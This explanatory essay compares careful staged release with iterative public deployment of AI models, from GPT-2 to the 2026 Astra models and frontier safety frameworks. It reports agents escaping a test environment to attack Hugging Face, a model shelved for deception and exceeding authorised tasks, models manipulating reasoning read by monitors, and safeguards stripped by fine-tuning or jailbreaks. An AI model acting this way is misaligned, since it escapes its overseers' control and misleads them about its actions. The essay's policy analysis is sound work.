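# Careful Staged Release or Fast Public Experimentation: The Dispute over How to Release AI Models Safely

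## How AI models are released, and how the dispute began

An AI model that writes text or makes pictures is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means deciding who can use it and on what terms, and so far the companies that train the models have mostly made that decision themselves.

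AI developers disagree about how to release models safely, and so do the researchers who study them. Some would test a new model privately and then widen access in steps, with a check before each step (staged release), because a mistake made in front of the whole public may be impossible to undo. Others would release successive models to real users and use what they learn to make the next one safer (iterative deployment), arguing that laboratory tests miss much of what real use reveals. Some would go further and publish the weights for anyone to download. Critics of the rush to release models call it reckless. The dispute took its present form in 2019, when OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-2 and at first refused to release it. People who had worked on that decision were still arguing over its meaning six years later.

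### The range of access

Irene Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's main report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), written there, is the standard history of how developers give access to their models. It places models from 2018 to 2022 on a scale with six positions: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available to programmers through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which means the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights. The more open a release is, the more outsiders can audit and study the model, and the less the developer can control it. More closed releases let a few rich companies decide what the technology does and for whom, which Solaiman counted as a harm in its own right.

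Staged release is a way of moving along this scale rather than a position on it. Four positions are enough for arguments about safety.

| Who has access | Who can study the model | Who can misuse it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company only (internal deployment) | The developer's own staff | Staff, or a thief who gets into the company's systems | Yes, by switching the model off |
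| Selected partners | Staff, plus the testers and researchers the developer picks | The partners, and anyone they share access with | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's computers; not reliably, if partners hold a copy |
| The public, through a hosted service | Anyone, but mostly by typing things in and seeing what comes out | Anyone who gets past the safeguards | Yes: the developer can limit, change or withdraw access |
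| The public, with open weights | Anyone with the hardware, down to the model's inner workings | Anyone with the hardware, with the safeguards stripped out if they like | No |

A model can cause problems even when only the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was a small internal release, and OpenAI could fully reverse it.

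A research partner who depends on the developer for early access has a reason not to publish anything too unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets access. Both partners and developers can also leak a model. In 2022, for example, the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked twelve days in. Solaiman noted that people tend to forget that a staged plan depends on security.

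A developer can partly reverse the release of a hosted model by shutting it down. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of launching it, after users pointed out that it readily produced disinformation. But shutting down a model does not remove the text people have already generated with it or undo what rivals learned from seeing it work.

Open weights are the only case where the answer in the last column is no. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the first one stays wherever people have copied it. Some licences forbid harmful uses, but Solaiman judged them hard to enforce because nobody can monitor what a downloaded model does. Large models are too big for ordinary home computers, which limits who can run them to some extent, but less so as hardware improves and companies rent out more powerful machines.

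### Tests, safeguards and fine-tuning

Developers run pre-deployment evaluations to test a model's abilities and behaviour before anyone outside the test group uses it. Many of these evaluations are fixed sets of tasks that the developer can score and compare across models. Red teaming is less structured. People deliberately try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults they find. These faults may lie in what users can get out of the model or in the model itself. Researchers use the term misalignment for cases where a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

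Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour after a model is released. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor use, and check who holds an account. Choosing what to block is both a technical decision and a judgement about values. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, mostly blocked sexual images and let violent ones through. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It doesn't change the model itself, so the developer of a hosted model can find the jailbreak in its records and try to block it for all users at once.

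Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it picks up a style, a subject or a habit. This takes far less data and computing than the original training. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse, but someone who has the weights can use it to teach them to stop refusing. Downloading a model also lets users avoid the other safeguards. Monitoring and account checks run only on the developer's computers, and users can switch off a filter that comes with the file.

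GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, not to refuse harmful requests, so users didn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI also had no hosted service through which it could monitor them. It could either publish the model's weights or keep them private.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening line for several paragraphs in roughly the same style. It was weak by later standards. OpenAI reported that about half the samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, and that the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

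In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, and release only a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It said it feared that people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale", such as misleading news stories, impersonation, faked posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish the work. It hoped to limit the number of organisations able to do so at first and give the field time to talk.

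The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, believing that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked the company to release the model and remarked on the flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". That phrase became associated with GPT-2, although OpenAI's announcement does not contain it.

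OpenAI then carried out the release in four steps over nine months. The model sizes below come from its full report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company's earlier posts give slightly lower figures for the same models.

| 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
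| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detection software, and the updated report |

Each of these steps put weights on the internet permanently. The stages were successively larger versions of the model. The reasoning was that smaller versions write less coherently, so they are less useful to spammers, and that what people did with a small version would be a guide to the next. Today, "staged release" usually means giving more and more people access to one model.

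Alongside its staged public release, OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with outside partners in May. By August it was working with four university groups. Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute looked at possible use by extremists, Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. Some partners received the model itself, and others received a secure way to query it. The contract barred partners from passing the model on and required them to report every four weeks and to give OpenAI any manuscript thirty days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

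By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published *OpenGPT-2* that month, more than two months before OpenAI released its full model. They offered the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version to anyone who wanted to build on it, and observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to reproduce. Their version had cost about $50,000 in rented computing.

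Some laboratories, however, followed the same cautious approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face withheld some of its models.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, along with its findings. In Cornell's survey, people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. The Middlebury group had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 per cent of the model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse.

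That last finding comes from Solaiman and colleagues' monitoring of public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code to do it. There was less talk by May than in February, and they attributed the early interest to press coverage. They acknowledged that states and skilled criminals do not plan in public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The search therefore covered amateurs fairly well and professionals hardly at all. Still, withholding the largest model cannot fully explain the lack of observed misuse, because a version that readers found almost as convincing had been public since August, and so had the Brown copy. More likely, GPT-2 was not very useful to the people OpenAI worried about, at least not yet.

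OpenAI did not repeat the method. From June 2020 it offered its newer models through a hosted service, where it could monitor what users did and cut off their access. Solaiman's survey shows that other developers of large language models also limited access more often after GPT-2, especially big companies. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) shows that the scarcity OpenAI had relied on for GPT-2 was gone, at least for the smallest version.

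### The quarrel of 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any mental task a person can) to arrive in a sudden jump. Preparing for a jump meant practising on current systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was its approach to GPT-2. The company now expected steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

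Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and was the second author of the 2019 report, objected. He had since left OpenAI after several years as its head of policy research. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. In his view, none of this rested on a belief in sudden jumps. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his larger worry that if GPT-2 becomes the standard example of silly caution, the next person who wants to delay a model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

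The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive. They are about spam, fake news and impersonation, and do not mention sudden leaps to general intelligence. But OpenAI's later reading also has some basis, since the staged release was a rehearsal for later models, whatever theory of progress lay behind it. In November 2019 the company acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it was keeping to its schedule to give developers of "future powerful models" a test case.

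Whether the staged release counts as iterative deployment depends on how strictly one defines the term. OpenAI learned from each step and used the lessons to decide on the next, but not to make the model safer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model it released in November was the same one it had announced in February, with a detector and better documentation added.

Brundage also granted that, in hindsight, releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine, but he denied that this made it responsible "given info at the time", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. This seems right, since a precaution against a harm that never comes may still have been sensible. It leaves open how many such precautions are justified if the harms keep failing to appear. Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, was less comfortable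 when he looked back. As quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark thought that one can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of predicting when, which makes it awkward to base present policy on an imagined future risk.

A month after the quarrel, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation, the original fear, among its critical risks.

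### Speed, breadth and weights

Releasing a model involves at least three independent decisions: how quickly to release it, how widely, and whether to include the weights. Much of the confusion over GPT-2 comes from treating these as one decision. OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly, to everyone, with the weights. Some of its university partners got the weights before the public did, which was a fast but narrow release. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers and opens to everyone on its first day is released quickly and widely but without the weights, so the developer can still shut it down.

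In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputed OpenAI's account of its own history. He argued that the critics of 2019 wanted the full weights immediately, when nobody knew what the effect would be, rather than a hosted service that OpenAI could switch off if something went wrong. He accepted iterative deployment for the models of 2025, with proper precautions, and thought a developer that kept the weights could responsibly move much faster because it would have more options if things went badly.

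Someone can consistently favour early public release and oppose open weights, and OpenAI has mostly acted that way since 2020. Someone else can favour open weights but want months of testing first. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can quickly change how fast and how widely it expands access, but it can't take the weights back once it has published them.

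## The case for careful staged release

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can stop a release at any point. Supporters of careful staged release want the developer to decide beforehand which conditions would make it stop, and to check for those conditions before each step. Many large developers say they do roughly this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies that have published such policies. One element the policies share is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added new protections.

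### How a release gate works

The procedure starts before the model exists, when the developer works out how a future model could contribute to severe harm and which abilities that would require. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, defines its main thresholds as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to contribute to such harm. Setting the threshold early matters because a company that has already spent a great deal of money on a finished model, especially one with a rival about to launch, will be tempted to set the threshold just above what its own model can do.

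Staff then measure what the model can do at its best, because outsiders may later try harder than the testers did. Google DeepMind therefore tries to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time. It also sets an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous, because staff test only at intervals and a model can improve between tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company has to assess more closely how near it is to the dangerous level and write a response plan, but the release doesn't automatically stop. The plan usually involves adding safeguards, but if the model is still far from the dangerous level, the company may move the alert threshold instead.

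If the model has reached the real threshold, the company adds safeguards and tests them, partly by red teaming. Staff then estimate how much risk remains. For the most serious thresholds, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers write similar cases in aviation and nuclear power. The company can release the model widely only after an internal governance body approves the assessment.

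Access can then widen in steps. Google DeepMind counts the size of a release as part of its risk, since a small private trial can do less damage than a public launch. It may therefore give a few trusted testers access before finishing the full assessment, if the governance body agrees. The company monitors use and can reopen the safety case after an incident. At each step, a developer can widen access, keep it at its current level while fixing a problem, or shut the model off.

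### Three thresholds

The frameworks differ in detail. The table shows one threshold each from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Google DeepMind's framework, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| Developer and danger | A model reaches the threshold if it can | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters with exemptions for trusted users, continual red teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft |
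| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before wide release |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks, "Critical" level | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |

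Anthropic's threshold concerns amateurs. It thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Many of the safeguards target jailbreaks because a great many people have science degrees, and one reliable jailbreak could help all of them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

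Google DeepMind's threshold leaves more to judgement, and the company acknowledges that its assessments are often partly subjective. The company measures added harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold doesn't rise as rivals' models improve. When deciding whether to release a model, however, it may consider marginal risk, the harm a release would add beyond what existing tools already make possible. If a similar public model has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own would add little harm.

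On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, had performed so well in tests over the previous few days that the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response to risky actions.

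Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the extra work on safeguards to the early evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent.

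On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model's strongest cyber abilities from general users.

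So the threshold did change what OpenAI did, and acting on it required some sacrifice. Public release came 27 days after the first alarm. Whether that was long enough depends on how good the new safeguards were, which OpenAI judged for itself. OpenAI had also set the Critical threshold in advance without fully deciding what to do on reaching it, a gap that the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework while preparing its first Critical model for release.

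### Why check first

People who favour careful staged release can agree that developers learn from real use, but they object to relying on it to learn about dangers where the first bad case may be very harmful or impossible to put right. The clearest example is leaked model weights, which nobody can recall. Google DeepMind therefore wants strong protection for the weights of models that reach its misuse thresholds.

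Hosted models are easier to shut down, but they can still cause harm before anyone notices a problem, and shutting them down does not fix systems that attackers have already broken into. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, but a large group of agents can do a lot in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimates that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He acknowledges that the July incident itself hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

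Outsiders also need time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before the same abilities become widely available, but these repairs take time because much of the world's software is insecure and its upkeep is underfunded.

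Such a delay helps only if the right defenders have the model in the meantime. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and public agencies. In a staged release, the developer chooses which defenders get access first, and a hospital or small software project it overlooks has to wait as long as the attackers do.

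These arguments are stronger for some dangers than for others, as Google DeepMind's advice on protecting model weights reflects. The company warns that a leak could be highly damaging where chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are concerned, because defences against some of these threats are hard to build. For cyberattacks, it thinks automated defence and adaptation by society could help, so even tighter security is probably not worth the lost innovation. It expects harm from manipulative models to develop more slowly. The case for waiting is therefore strongest in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch.

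Societies have held back many useful technologies for the sake of safety. Before the current frameworks existed, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including the moratorium that early genetic engineers placed on their own work, nuclear energy, and the full trials of covid vaccines. She used them to answer people who thought any slowdown of AI would be radical or impossible. Her examples also show how much harm caution can do. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace described some of this caution as probably excessive. The examples show that restraint is possible, but whether it is right for AI depends on the particular danger and on how people use the extra time.

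### Amodei and Pachocki on slowing down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the checks should begin before release. He wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

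Amodei gives two reasons for asking for more caution now. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He thinks this has begun across the industry and has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face incident, which he asks every frontier company to treat as if it had happened to them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

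His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like the access its employees have. Anthropic commits to this whether or not others follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities may advance. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
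3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Amodei also concedes that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes a slowdown that gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if they used the time well.

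Amodei's argument supports part of the case for moving fast. If developers had stopped in 2023, they would have had little to study. They now know more about misalignment because they kept going. But Amodei is talking about building models, not releasing them. Researchers can study a strong model inside the company, or through a small group of outside testers, without offering it to a hundred million people. His argument therefore doesn't show that the public must use a model before its problems appear.

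Amodei's position also resembles an objection to slowing down that Grace had heard and listed in 2022. On that view, safety work goes best just before someone builds a dangerous system, so developers should get as close as they can to building one and then stop. But it is hard to know when they are close. Amodei thinks they are now, but also that progress has recently sped up, which makes the distance harder to judge and leaves less time to correct a mistake.

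OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar view in "An Alien Mind", an essay published over the Labor Day weekend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes and expects that companies will routinely choose to slow down until the industry has agreed on common safety standards. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

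Pachocki worries most that developers are losing one of their best ways of checking models, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of misbehaviour. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning, and they can now do some complicated tasks without writing any out. He expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring.

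Pachocki also said the strongest reason he could see to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defensive systems. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The two parts of Pachocki's view don't strictly contradict each other, because a company could build defensive systems while keeping to a speed limit. But the need for defences does not by itself determine what the limit should be, and a company in a hurry could use it to justify almost any speed.

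OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, took up part of Pachocki's position. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Companies would then face a check on training as well as on release. OpenAI treated full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

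### GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

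The capability thresholds above concern what a model could do in the wrong hands or with the wrong aims, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed these tests because of how it behaved. An AI office assistant with ordinary abilities could fail in the same way, for instance by deleting files nobody had asked it to touch and then reporting that nothing had gone wrong.

The next day the Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published several responses in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said OpenAI was right to stop the release and that it was peculiar anyone should debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said that accurate reporting includes telling the user about any action the model could not complete,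 and that this matters more once agents have access to files and accounts. He also warned that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how a group will behave. But he said the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He added that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without fixing the underlying fault, so the developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and thought talk of slowing down was a distraction from the need for enforceable regulation led by governments.

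OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). It has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 shows that a leading developer will give up a planned launch after poor test results. It is weaker evidence that the tests prevented serious harm, because the public never used GPT-6.1 and there is nothing to compare. OpenAI also gave up less than it might have, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. The release of GPT-6.2 implies that OpenAI was satisfied with it, but Barez's question about whether such improvements hold outside the tests applies to that model too.

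### Who checks the developer

In all these cases the company wrote the standard, ran or commissioned the tests and decided whether the model had passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders makes the initial recommendations on safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

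Companies can also loosen their standards, and competition gives them a reason to. OpenAI had said it would release nothing above medium risk, but Fortune reported in April 2025 that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to use safeguards that would bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

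This is a serious argument, but it leaves a gap. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure is greatest.

Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He names METR as an example of a suitable organisation and compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. An evaluator who is there every day can see what the company might leave out of a report, such as a test result that staff explained away or a monitor that nobody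 had switched on.

This would go well beyond the outside review that Anthropic already requires of itself. Under its July 2026 policy, an outside reviewer must examine a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the company's trust asks for a review. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives nearly the whole text, and has about 30 days to comment. A separate yearly review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

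Embedded evaluators would make it much harder for a company to break its own rules quietly. They would do less about rules that are too lax, and Amodei's description of their job does not include the power to block a release. The comparison with banking is weakest here, because bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot send them away. But Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Pachocki, as Kahn reported, would go further and make the safety frameworks themselves mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

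## The case for early public release under the developer's control

Evaluators inside a company would see more than outsiders do, but they would still mostly observe a model in situations that somebody had thought to set up. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that developers also need to see what happens when ordinary people use a model. It told the US government in a 2024 comment on open weights that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company therefore favours releasing hosted models to the public fairly early.

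One argument for early public release is that wide use reveals rare faults that a small group of testers would probably miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, two hundred testers who hold fifty conversations each have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day. The developer can then look for it in the records and try to fix it. But if the fault is dangerous, about ten people a day will encounter it until someone notices.

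### OpenAI's doctrine

The classic statement of this case is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. The company planned to release successively more powerful systems and learn from running them, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It argued that planning without this experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. A gradual transition would also give people and lawmakers time to try the systems, adapt the economy, write rules and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped this approach would lead to fewer situations with only one chance to get things right.

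OpenAI promised to grow more cautious as its systems approached artificial general intelligence, and to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. This did not reassure the blogger Scott Alexander. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the company to an oil firm that doesn't regret its past business or plan to stop, but intends to get everything right at some indefinite future point. He worried that such a firm would keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

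OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly answers this objection. It paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and, as it later reported, did not restart its large frontier training run until 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. It changed course without waiting for a catastrophe, although its agents had already attacked another company.

In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI justified this practice by arguing that if progress is steady, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". For example, it said, people who expected a sudden jump thought the launch of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn.

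OpenAI still defends iterative deployment. Ziad Reslan, of its product policy staff, explained the rationale in January 2026 on an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026), where the approach was introduced as controversial at times. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that iterative deployment was one of the most important things the company had figured out. He wrote that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each new level of ability. He added that OpenAI did not mean iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

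Altman also gave a political reason for early release. He thinks it would be much better for people to hold the power of superintelligence in a decentralised way than for a handful of companies to end up controlling it. This is a reason to give many people access even if the developer learns nothing from doing so.

### What the argument assumes

The safety argument depends on four claims:

- Progress is continuous, so today's model resembles tomorrow's and lessons from one apply to the next.
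- The failures people see now are small.
- The developer can see those failures and then patch the model or withdraw it.
- Society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others, and OpenAI's conclusions don't all need the same ones.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Using this model teaches the developer how to make the next one safe | The two models are alike, and the developer can see what goes wrong |
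| The developer may release a model while some doubts remain | Its failures are small, and the developer can patch or withdraw it in time |
| Several modest releases are better than one big one | Society copes better with small steps, and has time to adapt between them |
| The public should have the model, rather than a few hundred partners | Public use reveals things that partners would miss, or brings benefits worth the extra risk |

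The claim that failures are small is harder to defend now than in 2023, when OpenAI's models mostly produced text for people to read. OpenAI says Astra can break into well-protected computer systems by itself. Even if Astra differed only slightly from its predecessor, that difference could be enough to let it do something very harmful.

Adaptation depends on the time between releases as well as the size of each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart, which is very little time for a legislature. Between the two releases, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, warned in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that time was running out to set up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. His warning suggests that adaptation is falling behind, but not that secrecy would have helped, since lawmakers who had never used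 the earlier models might be even less prepared.

OpenAI's best recent example does little to support the last conclusion in the table. The company's staff tried a model built for long tasks and found failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI said this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It then added new safeguards and replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. But the users were a limited number of OpenAI's own staff, whom the company could monitor closely, so the episode supports careful staged release at least as well as it supports early public release.

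### Mowshowitz on continuity

Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of 2025 but objected to the assumption of continuity behind it, because a company that relied on that assumption could keep releasing models after it was no longer safe.

He worried about what he calls phase changes, points between one model and the next where the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new dangers. He did not expect AI to go from nearly useless to self-improving overnight. But just as water warms gradually and then boils, a model's general usefulness could improve steadily while one safeguard, such as a human check on its work, went from adequate to useless.

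Mowshowitz thought this kind of change had plausibly happened several times already. His candidates included GPT-3, GPT-4, OpenAI's first reasoning model o1, and Deep Research, an agent that carries out research online. OpenAI could reply that it released all of them without a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz argues that past success is a poor guide when abilities grow exponentially. If a danger doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond, a government that waits until the harm is obvious will respond too late, because the danger will have grown eightfold.

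He worried most about future phase changes in which safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He thought the two would quite likely coincide, because greater ability is a cause of both. In that case, a developer's experience with weaker models could give it false confidence.

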